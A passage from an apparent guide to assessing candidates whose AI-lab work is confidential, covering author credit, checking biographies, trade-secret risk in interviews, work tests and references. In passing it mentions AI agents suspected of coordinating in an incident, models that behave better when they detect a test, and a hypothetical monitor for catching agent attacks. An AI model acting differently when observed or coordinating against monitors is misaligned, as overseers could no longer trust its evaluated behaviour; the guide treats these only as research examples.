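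Brundage and colleagues list 59 authors without job titles but explain the order. The first five contributed equally, and the rest follow "roughly in order of contribution", so the tenth author probably did more than the fortieth. The fortieth may not have written anything, since some authors contributed by reviewing a section or taking part in a workshop. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is second to last, which indicates a smaller contribution here, although in many machine-learning papers a famous name near the end belongs to a supervisor.

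The title page of the monitorability paper gives only a name and an employer for most authors. It marks two of the 41 as equal first authors and three as equal senior authors, and lists the other 36 in two alphabetical groups of eighteen. The first group may have done more than the second, but the page doesn't explain the division. Jasmine Wang, then at the UK AI Security Institute, is last in the first group because of her surname, and an evaluator who read the order as a ranking would underrate her. The page also lists four non-authors who supported the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton, as "expert endorsers".

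In 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident under the company's name, with no contributors section. The report's account of the response refers to "an internal team" and "on-call response staff". An outsider can learn from such a document what work was done and when, but nothing about any individual.

| Credit given | Example | What an outsider can infer about one person |
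|---|---|---|
| Names with areas and some titles | GPT-4 report, 2023 | Presence and area of work; for some, the role |
| Names in an explained order | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Presence and a rough share of the work |
| Names and employers, few marks | Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | Presence and employer; the role only for first and senior authors |
| Company name only | OpenAI's incident report, 2026 | Nothing |

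### Worked example: three biographies from October 2026

On October 8, 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published an open letter to its safety oversight bodies. The reasons for the dismissals are in dispute. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* includes a short biography of each signatory, and these are good practice material because they make many claims about internal work in a few lines. The exercise is about what an outsider could check, not how good the three are.

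The table applies the four-part split to five of their statements. "Own account" means that the public support comes from the signatories themselves.

| Statement | Project existed | Person worked on it | Did the stated part | Part mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of the monitorability paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open to any reader's judgement |
| Korbak was METR's technical contact | Yes | Own account | Own account | Can't be separated from colleagues' work |
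| Korbak worked on the cause of a drop in monitorability | Problem: yes, by the letter's quotation; project: own account | Own account | Own account | Not claimed |
| Wang co-led the safety cases programme | Look for published safety cases | Own account; press confirms a safety role | Own account | Not claimed |
| Wang coined the term "pacing" | Look for the petition that used it | Own account | Can be disproved, hardly proved | Petition's support is some evidence |

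The co-authored paper is the easiest to check. Its title page marks Korbak and Mikita Balesni as equal first authors and lists Wang as an author. The three also wrote that they "started" the paper. An author list can't show this, but any of the other 38 authors might know whether it's true.

The title page also helps with dates. In July 2025 it listed Korbak and Wang at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation. If those affiliations were current, their recent work at OpenAI lasted at most about fifteen months. Korbak's biography goes from Anthropic to OpenAI without mentioning the institute. The omission is normal in a two-sentence biography, but it shows why an evaluator should build the timeline from several documents.

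An older public record similarly supports Wang's biography. She wrote that she was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019 and co-authored the Trustworthy AI report. The report, by Brundage and colleagues, lists her among its five equal contributors, with a footnote that she did part of the work while at OpenAI. This confirms her authorship and employer, but not that she was an intern or which team she was on.

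The role of METR contact is harder to verify. Wijk and colleagues confirm the investigation and its dates. They were on OpenAI's premises for six days between late July and mid-August and exchanged drafts with the company until August 24. Somebody at OpenAI must have answered their questions and arranged the data, but their account doesn't identify a contact. They praise the researchers they met as forthcoming, but only as a group.

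Press reports add less than they seem to. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, states as fact that Korbak was the technical point of contact. The article appeared the day after the letter and links to it, so the letter may be its source. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, instead cites Korbak's own post for the statement that talking to METR was his job. An evaluator who counted the letter, the post and the two articles as four confirmations would have only one person's word. With Korbak's permission, the evaluator could probably settle the matter by asking METR a short question.

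For the internal technical problem, the three quote public statements by "Jakub", evidently OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that monitorability is fragile and getting worse. The evaluator should find the original statements, which would confirm that the problem was real but not who worked on it. Korbak is said to have "worked on identifying" the cause, which is not a claim to have found it, and Balesni "was involved in" the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator summarising the file for a panel can easily turn these phrases into "solved" and "ran", and then blame the candidate for exaggerating.

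A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If OpenAI has published any, their author lists are the place to look for Wang's name. The press describes her job differently than the letter does. Forlini calls her a program manager on the safety team, while Chan and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) call all three people researchers. The OpenAI statement quoted by CBS News gives their first names and no titles, so it confirms only that they worked there.

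These descriptions can all be true. A program manager can co-lead a programme, and reporters often use "researcher" for anyone on a safety team. Even official descriptions of the same person vary. In METR's copy of the incident report, Ryan Greenblatt is "a Redwood Research staff member contracting with METR", but in the copy from Redwood, a safety research organisation, he is Redwood's chief scientist. Differing titles are a reason to ask what the person did each week, especially if the vacancy is for a researcher and the earlier job may have been mostly coordination, or the reverse.

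Public records can disprove a claim to have coined a term, but they can't prove it. The claim that Wang coined "pacing" is wrong if someone else used the word in the same sense earlier. Even if Wang's is the earliest public use, a colleague may have said it first in a meeting. The word is also too common for a plain search, so the evaluator would have to look for it near phrases such as "frontier AI". According to the letter, the term became popular through a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The petition would be evidence that the idea caught on, but not of research ability. Balesni's claim to be "one of the first" to notice that models could tell when someone was testing them is similarly hard to check, though it could be true even if several people noticed earlier.

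The letter also says Korbak "co-authored OpenAI's safety strategy" but gives no title or date for that document. Before searching, asking which document this is and whether it is public would keep the evaluator from checking the wrong one.

### When the search finds nothing

A search finds only work that a lab chose to reveal, or that a court or patent office made it reveal, so the results depend on the lab's policy as well as on the person. Someone who checked test questions for leaks in 2023 could be named in the GPT-4 report, while someone who spent the summer of 2026 investigating the Hugging Face incident is not named in OpenAI's report on it. Disputes over what a lab will publish, like the one eWeek covered among OpenAI's economic researchers, can also affect whose work outsiders are able to find.

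Comparing a candidate from a secretive team with one from an open team favours the second, whoever is better. It is fairer to compare candidates with their own colleagues. Suppose an hour's search finds nothing on an applicant from a lab's security team. The evaluator can spend another twenty minutes searching for three people known to have worked on the same team in the same years. If nothing turns up for them either, the missing record reflects the lab's habits and shouldn't lower the applicant's score. If all three appear in two system cards and the applicant in neither, the evaluator can ask why. There may still be an innocent reason, such as the applicant having left before the lists were drawn up.

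## Interviews and work tests that need no secrets

Public records may confirm that a candidate's project existed without showing whether the candidate is good at research. An interview or work test can help by letting the evaluator watch the candidate think through a problem they are both free to discuss. But discussing past work can reveal a lab's trade secrets, and the lab may then sue the candidate, the evaluator or both.

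### The evaluator's legal risk

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI and had admitted this in writing with a lawyer present. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Judge Rita Lin signed on September 2, barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession.

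OpenAI withdrew its offer. FBI agents had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Each count of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the cases by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The judge's order meant that xAI had enough evidence for temporary measures, which require less evidence than proving theft at a trial.

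xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI itself and had merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI tried again in March, this time concentrating on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI typically asks candidates to present a past project, and that Li's slides, marked "confidential" on the first page, described xAI's training recipes, the methods that had worked best and the problems it had run into.

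On June 15, 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the suit for good. Her reasoning, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, bears directly on job interviews:

- Asking about past work is a routine part of hiring. It does not by itself encourage a candidate to reveal secrets, and a contrary rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".
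- Li's disclosure could count against OpenAI only if OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing a trade secret and that Li was breaking a duty or making a mistake by revealing it. The label on the slides did not establish this. Li might have used them only as speaking notes, the interviewers might have thought "confidential" referred to his promise to keep the recruitment quiet, and plenty of confidential information is not a trade secret.
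- Even with that knowledge, passively hearing a secret is not "acquiring" it under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which requires active conduct.

OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a harassment campaign by Musk, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge dismissed the suit without endorsing either claim, and she left some of xAI's allegations undecided.

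| xAI's allegation | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| Li kept xAI's confidential files | Enough evidence for a temporary order |
| Li revealed trade secrets in his presentation | Undecided |
| OpenAI encouraged him to take or reveal them | The alleged facts do not support it |
| OpenAI knew that it was hearing trade secrets | The alleged facts do not support it |
| OpenAI used xAI's secrets | The alleged facts do not support it (February ruling) |

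An evaluator shouldn't treat the ruling as permission to listen to anything. It comes from one trial judge, and other courts may disagree. Judge Lin contrasted the case with one in which a company allegedly received a technical report marked with the owner's name and "Internal Only", along with a warning not to show it to others. An interviewer who accepts a file like that, or presses for a detail after the candidate has called it secret, is in a much weaker position than OpenAI was. So is an employer that later uses what it heard, because the Act treats use as a separate wrong. English law differs, since someone who ought to realise that information is confidential can owe a duty not to use it.

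Defending a lawsuit also costs money, even for the winner. OpenAI could afford the lawyers, but a ten-person nonprofit might not survive the case. The candidate usually has the most to lose, as Li's withdrawn offer suggests.

### A written instruction for candidates

The simplest protection is a short note that goes to every candidate with the interview invitation. An evaluator could adapt this one:

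> We want to see how you reason about research problems. Please don't tell us anything you must keep confidential, and don't bring or send documents, code, data or slides from confidential work. If you can't answer a question without revealing something confidential, you can say "I can't discuss that" without explaining why. We will ask something else, and your score won't suffer. When we ask for an example, you may use published work, work from before you joined the lab, or an invented case. If you aren't sure whether your agreements allow you to share something, please leave it out, as we can't advise you on them. If you tell us you've revealed something by mistake, we'll stop, and we won't write it down or use it. You may use AI tools for the written task, but please don't use them in the live interview.

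The note also protects the evaluator, since it is dated proof that nobody asked for secrets. It only helps if the interviewers follow it. Asking for "a deep technical talk on your most recent project" would contradict the note, so it's better to ask for a talk on a published paper, either the candidate's or someone else's.

If a candidate reveals something confidential anyway, the interviewer should interrupt, change the subject, and record only that this happened and when. The interviewer shouldn't repeat the information to colleagues, even to ask whether it is secret, because a lawyer should decide that.

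### Questions that test judgement without details

A structured interview asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. This format suits confidential work because the evaluator can check each question for legal problems beforehand, and a candidate from a university can answer it too. One hypothetical candidate spent two years at Google DeepMind building monitors, programs that watch AI agents and flag bad behaviour.

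**An interviewer can ask the candidate to work through a published problem with the same structure as their confidential work.** For example, the interviewer could draw on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and ask, "You have six days and 18.8 million entries from a file store, and you suspect that some agents were coordinating. What do you read first? What would convince you that they weren't?"

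A weak answer has a model read everything and ignores how often the model would be wrong. A better one combines a targeted search with a random sample, and hides some known examples in the data to measure how many the search misses. An excellent candidate will also see that finding no coordination in a random sample proves little. If the sample has 3,000 entries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 3,000 (the usual 95% limit), or some 18,800 entries in the whole store. A candidate from OpenAI may know unpublished facts about this incident and should get a different problem.

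**Critique of a public paper.** The evaluator sends a short paper two days before the interview and asks which claim the candidate trusts least, what small experiment would test it, and how the paper could be defended. A university paper is the safest choice for anyone with a non-disparagement clause. A paper that other researchers have failed to replicate is useful because the evaluator then knows of at least one real flaw. AI tools can write a decent critique in minutes, so most of the marks should be for answers to follow-up questions such as "Suppose your experiment came out the other way. What would you believe then?"

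Interviewers can ask how a candidate chooses or abandons a line of work: "Tell me about a project you gave up. Leave out the subject if you need to. What had you expected to see, what did you see, and who disagreed with you?" Candidates may not realise how careful they need to be, because knowing which methods fail can be valuable to a competitor. The slides in the xAI case allegedly covered problems with the company's training as well as its successes. Candidates can avoid this risk by choosing a project from before they joined the lab. The evaluator can't check the story during the interview, and an articulate candidate may have polished it, so it should count for less than reasoning the panel observes directly.

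The panel should agree on what each score means before the first interview.

| Question | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problem | Names a tool or method but not how it could fail | Gives a workable plan and one check on it | Measures the plan's own errors and says what would change the conclusion |
| Public paper | Summarises it, or objects only to the style | Finds a real flaw | Finds the flaw that matters most and a cheap way to test it |
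| Abandoned work | Blames luck or colleagues | Gives a reason that fits the evidence at the time | Also had a stopping rule, or explains why having none was a mistake |

### When the candidate can't answer

Suppose the interviewer asks the monitoring researcher how she decided that her monitor was good enough to use. She replies that there was a threshold, but she can't say what it was or how the team set it. The interviewer says, "That's fine, please don't," and turns to a prepared substitute question from the list, about an invented monitor. This monitor catches 90 of 100 planted attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary actions. The agents it watches take a million actions a day, perhaps ten of which are attacks. The interviewer asks whether she would switch it on.

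She works out that the monitor would catch about nine attacks a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 1,100 would be real. She asks how many flags the staff can read, and suggests a slower second check on everything the monitor flags. Then she asks who wrote the planted attacks, because a real attacker may be harder to catch than a colleague imitating one. She adds that with only 100 examples, the true catch rate could be between about 83% and 94%. Her answers show the interviewer how she would set a threshold without revealing the lab's.

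The score sheet for that question should read "declined, substitute used, 5". It shouldn't have a line for openness or enthusiasm about past work, because a candidate who keeps a confidentiality agreement would lose points on it. The interviewer also has to avoid showing disappointment, since a candidate who notices it may start to say too much.

A candidate earns no points for refusing to answer. If they respond to every question, including those about invented cases, with "I can't discuss that", the panel has nothing to score. The interviewer can remind them that an invented case contains no secrets and ask once more.

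A candidate who offers to share secrets is giving a warning sign. Someone who says "I shouldn't tell you this, but..." is breaking a promise to one employer to impress another, and might later do the same with the new employer's secrets. The panel should distinguish this from a slip, because a nervous candidate who reveals one confidential number and then stops is much less worrying than one who arrives with a folder of internal slides.

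### How well these methods predict performance

Psychologists who study hiring measure a method's validity, which is the correlation between people's scores on it and ratings of their job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants is the better worker with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity. For a validity of 0.42 that is 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

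For two decades the standard figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which used meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) to summarise 85 years of research on 19 methods. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-examined the pooled studies and got lower estimates for most of the common methods. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the old and new figures side by side. In the table below, the low end is the value that a method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten, and the last column applies the formula above to the 2022 estimate.

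| Method | 1998 validity | 2022 validity | Low end | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

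The estimates fell mainly because of a statistical correction. An employer that hires only people with high test scores ends up with staff whose scores are bunched together, which weakens the correlation a researcher can observe among them. Researchers usually adjust the correlation upwards to compensate. For example, if applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees' scores, the standard formula turns an observed 0.25 into 0.36.

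Earlier meta-analyses took the size of this adjustment from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, then applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested people who were already employees. Their employers had almost never used that test to hire them, so their scores had hardly bunched together and needed little or no adjustment. For some methods, newer data also changed the estimate.

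Critics of the re-analysis replied that bunching can matter in studies of existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, if the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. They think it implausible that the typical study met both conditions. The new figures may still be somewhat too low, but structured interviews do clearly better than unstructured ones in both the old and new figures, so the practical advice would be much the same.

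Structured interviews have the highest average validity in the new figures, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues suspect that careful design accounts for some of that spread. At the bottom of the range, a structured interview predicts job performance no better than an average unstructured one. Years of experience barely predict performance, so four years at a famous lab should count for little without some evidence of what the person did there.

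All these numbers may overstate how well the methods work for frontier-lab researchers. These researchers have already passed one demanding selection process, so their scores will vary less. If they vary only two-thirds as much as ordinary applicants' scores, a validity of 0.42 drops to about 0.29. Research is also hard to rate. In most jobs a supervisor can judge a year's work at the end of the year, but a researcher may have one important idea in five years and look average in the other four. Finally, a correlation describes the whole range of applicants, so a method that separates the weak from the competent may be poor at finding the one exceptional person in a hundred.

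The methods that did best in the re-analysis involve doing or describing something close to the job, rather than measuring general traits such as personality. There is no obvious reason research would be an exception. An interviewer can also easily add a job-knowledge test by asking ten short questions about public methods for the candidate to answer aloud.

### Designing a paid research task

In a work test, the candidate does a task that resembles part of the job. A test for a safety researcher from a lab should use public data and open models, which anyone can download, so that neither side has to handle confidential material. The following design is hypothetical.

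The candidate gets a small open model and 600 requests, some of them harmful, and is asked whether the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Each request comes in two versions, one of which includes a sentence saying it is part of a safety test. The model refuses 71% of the harmful requests with that sentence and 62% without it. The evaluator has hidden a flaw in the data by making the versions with the sentence also describe the harm more bluntly. A careful candidate will notice this, rewrite some of the requests so that both versions are equally blunt, and see how much of the nine-point gap remains.

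The candidate has eight hours, in one day or two half-days within the same week, and receives perhaps $800 for the work. The evaluator pays for the computing and supplies a working setup, since someone who has used only a lab's internal tools for years might otherwise lose half the time on installation. The candidate hands in two pages of findings, the code, and a rough log of what they tried. The instructions should ask for methods that the candidate could cite from public sources, because a candidate can reveal an unpublished lab technique in a work test as easily as in an interview.

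| What the markers look for | Points | Full marks require |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 15 | Says what result would count against the hypothesis |
| Controls | 30 | Finds the hidden flaw and tests how much it matters |
| Correctness | 20 | A marker can rerun the code and get the same numbers |
| Interpretation | 25 | Claims no more than the data support and names the main remaining doubt |
| Clarity | 10 | A colleague could act on the two pages |

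A staff member who isn't marking removes names, employers and anything else that identifies the candidate from the files. Two people then score each report separately before comparing scores. If they differ by more than 15 points, a third person marks it. Blind marking matters because a panel that knows a report came from someone at a famous lab may assume its gaps are deliberate, but attribute gaps in another candidate's report to ignorance.

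Current lab employees may need a different arrangement, because their contracts may restrict outside work or give the employer rights over what they invent. The agreement Li signed at xAI, for example, covered inventions as well as confidential information. The evaluator can offer the task unpaid, though the employer may still have rights to the work, or postpone it until the candidate has resigned. Until then, the evaluator may have to rely on a longer interview.

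Even a good eight-hour task leaves out much of what lab researchers do. It can't show whether someone makes sensible choices about a multimillion-dollar training run that is too expensive to repeat. Some effects appear only in the largest models, so someone with good intuitions about them may look ordinary when working on a small one. A task done alone also can't show whether the candidate can persuade a product team to delay a launch or keep going through six months of failed experiments. If the job requires these abilities, referees will be a better source than any test.

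### What AI agents change

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs and can do many work tests, as Anthropic has seen in its own hiring. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, who make models run faster on specialised chips. Candidates had to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and could use AI. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. Several of its best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree with little on their CVs, so the test revealed ability that a public record would have missed.

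By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human solutions within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test from that point. The new version had a two-hour limit because the longer test had caused delays of several weeks. It remained useful for some months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in two hours.

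Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because engineers would have AI on the job. Raising the pass mark above Claude's score seemed no better, because candidates spend about half of the two hours reading the problem and would always lag behind the model. Hume next tried a realistic problem from Anthropic's own work, but Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems.

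The version that worked consists of unusual puzzles in a tiny programming language, far from anything in the model's training data. Hume says that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but that the test no longer resembles the job much. Labs have since released stronger models, so the puzzles may no longer work, and a similar test may not work for long.

For the research task above, the evaluator can use Hume's method by giving the task to the best available agent several times before any candidate sees it. If the agent finds the hidden flaw and writes a report that would pass, the evaluator can no longer learn much about a candidate from the written score. Grading a 40-minute conversation about the report may then be more practical than making the task harder. The candidate explains why they ran one experiment and not another, then plans the next step after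 the interviewer changes one of the results. Candidates who directed an agent well can usually do this without difficulty, but those who let it do their thinking usually struggle.

Candidates need to know the rules on AI before they start. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) is a usable model because it sets rules for each stage. Applicants may use Claude to polish a CV they drafted themselves, but not to invent experience. They must do take-home tests and live interviews without it unless Anthropic says otherwise. But banning AI in unsupervised work mostly penalises honest candidates, so a small organisation should probably allow it for anything done at home and forbid it only when an interviewer is present.

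Agents have also changed what "I built it" means. In 2022 a person who built a test suite had normally written most of the code. In 2026 the same words may describe someone who spent three weeks designing the tests and checking an agent's work, or someone who typed a paragraph and accepted the result. Both statements may be honest, so the evaluator needs a more exact contribution claim. Four questions usually produce one, and none of them requires a secret:

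- Who decided that the thing was worth building?
- What did you specify yourself, and what did you leave to the agent?
- How did you check that it worked, and what did the check catch?
- Which of the agent's suggestions did you reject?

The question about checking is probably the most revealing. Hume writes that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on hard debugging, system design, and finding ways to verify that systems are correct. A researcher who did that well for two years may have written very little code and still be the reason the project could be trusted. The year of the work also matters. Writing a complicated system by hand in 2021 is better evidence of programming skill than producing one in 2026, though that skill is now worth less to an employer.

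### A short test or a trial of several months

An employer or grantmaker with more time can offer a trial project of three to six months. People who know they are being watched for a few hours tend to give their best effort. Sackett and colleagues call this maximum performance and distinguish it from typical performance, which is how someone works over a long period and depends more on effort. Their example is a set of US Army studies from the 1980s, in which soldiers did tasks such as repairing a radio while an observer ticked off each step. An eight-hour research task is similar. A trial gets closer to typical performance, and can show whether a person picks good problems, drops bad ones and tells colleagues about mistakes.

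A trial is also far more expensive. At a salary of $200,000, three months cost $50,000, not counting the supervisor's time, so an organisation might test thirty people for eight hours each but try out only one or two. A trial excludes candidates who can't leave a permanent job for an uncertain one, including many who support a family or whose visa depends on their employer. It also won't work for someone whose non-compete clause has months left, unless the clause allows that kind of work.

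Trials can mislead in ways that short tests don't. A good supervisor may supply most of the ideas, and three months is short enough for one lucky or unlucky result to determine whether the project looks successful. The evaluator should write down at the start what would count as good work regardless of the results, such as a sensible decision about what to drop after the first month. A second person who hasn't worked with the candidate can then review the project notes, because a supervisor who has enjoyed working with someone for three months can find it hard to reject them.

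A structured interview and an eight-hour task are enough for most posts. A trial is needed only when a bad appointment would be hard to undo. Grantmakers have an easier option, since they can fund the first three months of a project and release the rest of the grant after reading what the researcher has produced. That work is new, so the researcher can show all of it.

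## References from colleagues who saw the work

Colleagues from the lab can describe what a work test leaves out, such as how a candidate handled a year-long project. In most hiring, a reference adds a second view of work that the evaluator can also inspect. When the work is confidential, a colleague may be the only person besides the candidate who can vouch for it, and has more reasons than usual to hold back.

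### Why a lab colleague may not be frank

References are biased in the candidate's favour because candidates don't list people who dislike them, and people who could write only a weak letter often decline, as NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out. Lab colleagues have further reasons to hold back, since they have normally signed the same NDA as the candidate and some also have a non-disparagement clause.

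Many of these colleagues hold equity in the lab, which gives them a reason to speak well of it. That shouldn't much affect what they say about whether the candidate runs careful experiments. Their equity matters more when the candidate's achievement embarrasses the company. If the candidate claims to have shown that a safeguard failed, a shareholder who confirms it is speaking against their own interest and deserves more belief than usual.

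A manager may sound lukewarm about a candidate they want to keep, or enthusiastic about one they would be glad to lose. A former colleague at another lab may be trying to hire the same person. Current employees may fear reprisal for talking to outsiders, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 probably made its staff more careful.

### How well references predict performance

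*Reference Reports* (Pajo, 1996) pooled eight studies of how well references predicted later performance and found an average correlation of 0.15. By the formula used above for interviews, the candidate with the better reference would be the better worker about 55% of the time. Pajo then corrected for unreliable performance ratings and for the narrow range of people hired, which raised the correlation to 0.32. That correction used assumed values because the studies seldom reported the real ones, and Sackett and colleagues later found this kind of adjustment too generous for other methods. The true correlation may well lie between 0.15 and 0.32.

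Pajo also sorted the references by how structured they were.

| Type of reference | Observed validity | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| Highly structured, with specific measures against overly generous ratings | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Structured, with several relevant ratings added up | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Semi-structured, usually a single relevant rating | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Unstructured, such as a general opinion | 0.11 | 0.24 |

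Most of that advantage came from studies that predicted success in training, where observed validity rose from 0.07 for unstructured references to 0.23 for highly structured ones. For performance on the job, the range was only 0.14 to 0.18. The studies are also old and mostly covered members of the armed forces, teachers, clerks and tradespeople, so the figures are at best a rough guide to references for AI researchers.

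Comparative ratings look more promising, though the evidence is thin. McCarthy and Goffin (2001), in *Improving the validity of letters of recommendation*, collected 544 letters on applicants to the Canadian military and tried three rating formats. Percentile ratings, in which referees rated applicants relative to other people, correlated with later performance at 0.42 after adjustment. Multi-item scales and rankings of traits gave no significant result. But the study had complete data for only 57 people, so the true correlation for percentile ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

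The wording of a scale can also reduce flattery. Pajo had people read a description of a teacher and rate the teacher on different forms. Ratings were less generous on a lopsided scale, where most options are favourable, than on an ordinary rating scale or an open form. Raters who liked the teacher were more generous. A lopsided scale might run "fair, good, very good, excellent, among the best I have worked with", which lets a kind referee choose "good" without feeling they have done harm.

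Some people are generous raters. *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* reports a correlation of 0.55 between how leniently 69 people rated themselves and how leniently they rated others. To separate that habit from a candidate's merit, an evaluator needs to hear from the same referee about several people. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied admissions to economics PhD programmes from 2013 to 2019 and found that referees who wrote several letters were more informative than those who wrote one. A fellowship programme that takes people from the same few labs every year could keep a private record of what each referee said and how the fellow turned out.

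Reassuring referees seems to achieve little. Walsh, Heighton and Dingens (2023), in *What should I say?*, asked 420 supervisors to imagine giving a reference for the employee they least liked working with. The instructions varied in whether they reminded supervisors that the applicant had consented, that the law protects honest factual references, and that the applicant wouldn't see the answers. No reminder on its own changed how much the supervisors feared the consequences or how much rudeness they reported. Promising confidentiality may have worked, but only alongside the legal reminder.

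In an older experiment with real letters, Ceci and Peters (1984) had students ask their advisers for several recommendations. As Pajo recounts, the advisers did give lower ratings when they thought the student wouldn't see them. Confidentiality is therefore worth offering, but an evaluator should promise only what the law allows, since in some countries candidates can ask to see the information an organisation holds about them. The legal protection that Walsh and colleagues describe is mainly against claims such as defamation, so a referee shouldn't assume that it overrides a contract with a lab.

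### Choosing referees by position

In the studies Pajo reviewed, previous supervisors were usually among the better predictors, though not by much. Browning (1968) compared 11 kinds of referee for newly hired teachers, and validity ranged from 0.23 for the previous supervisor to −0.03 for the professor who had taught them classroom practice. No single position gives a full view of a researcher, so it helps to choose referees who saw different things.

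| Referee | What they probably saw | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Goals, results, comparison with the rest of the team | May want to keep or lose the candidate; may not have read the code |
| Peer on the same project | Who had the ideas and who did the work | May be a friend or a rival for credit |
| Junior colleague | Teaching, fairness, response to bad news | May need the candidate's help later |
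| Collaborator at another organisation | How the candidate explained and defended the work | Saw only part of it; may depend on the lab's goodwill |
| Colleague who has since left | The same work, with less fear of reprisal | May still hold equity or have a clause; memory fades |

The evaluator can ask the candidate for about eight names across these positions, with the dates when they worked together, and then choose three or four. This gives the candidate less control over who speaks, while the evaluator still contacts only people the candidate has named. OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, recommends speaking with at least three references for about 20 minutes each, once only a few finalists remain.

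Candidates who still work at the lab may not have told anyone there that they are job hunting. It is safer to start with outside collaborators and colleagues who have left the lab, and to contact the current manager only after a conditional offer and with the candidate's agreement. Candidates who can't offer their current manager as a reference shouldn't lose points for it.

### A script that needs no project details

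Phone calls usually work better than letters because the evaluator can ask how the referee knows something. Letters are also hard to interpret. *A novel faculty development tool for writing a letter of recommendation* measured agreement between readers of the same medical recommendation letters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 on whether a letter contained stock phrases but only 0.28 on the applicant's abilities.

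It is best to send referees who work at labs the questions a day or two before the call, so that they can check their own agreements and are less likely to reveal something confidential by accident. The opening of the call can borrow from the Government of Canada's *Tips for the Reference Checker*, which advises telling reluctant referees that the applicant has authorised the call and that they won't be stating their organisation's official position.

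> The candidate has agreed to this call. I'm asking for your own view, not your employer's. Please don't tell me what the project was about, what it found or how anything works. You can skip any question without giving a reason, and I won't count that against the candidate. (1) When did you work together, and what were your positions? (2) What did you see for yourself, such as plans, code, results or meetings, and what did you hear from others? (3) Without naming anyone, where would you rank the candidate among the last ten people you worked with in similar jobs, with 1 as the strongest? Were the ten mostly junior or senior? (4) Here is one sentence from the CV that the candidate has cleared for this call. Is it accurate, too strong or too modest? (5) Without the candidate, would the work have happened at the same time, later, less well or not at all? (6) Which of these would you give the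 candidate first, and which last: choosing a problem, running experiments, checking results or managing people? (7) Have you discussed this reference with anyone? Are you hoping to hire the candidate, or to keep them?

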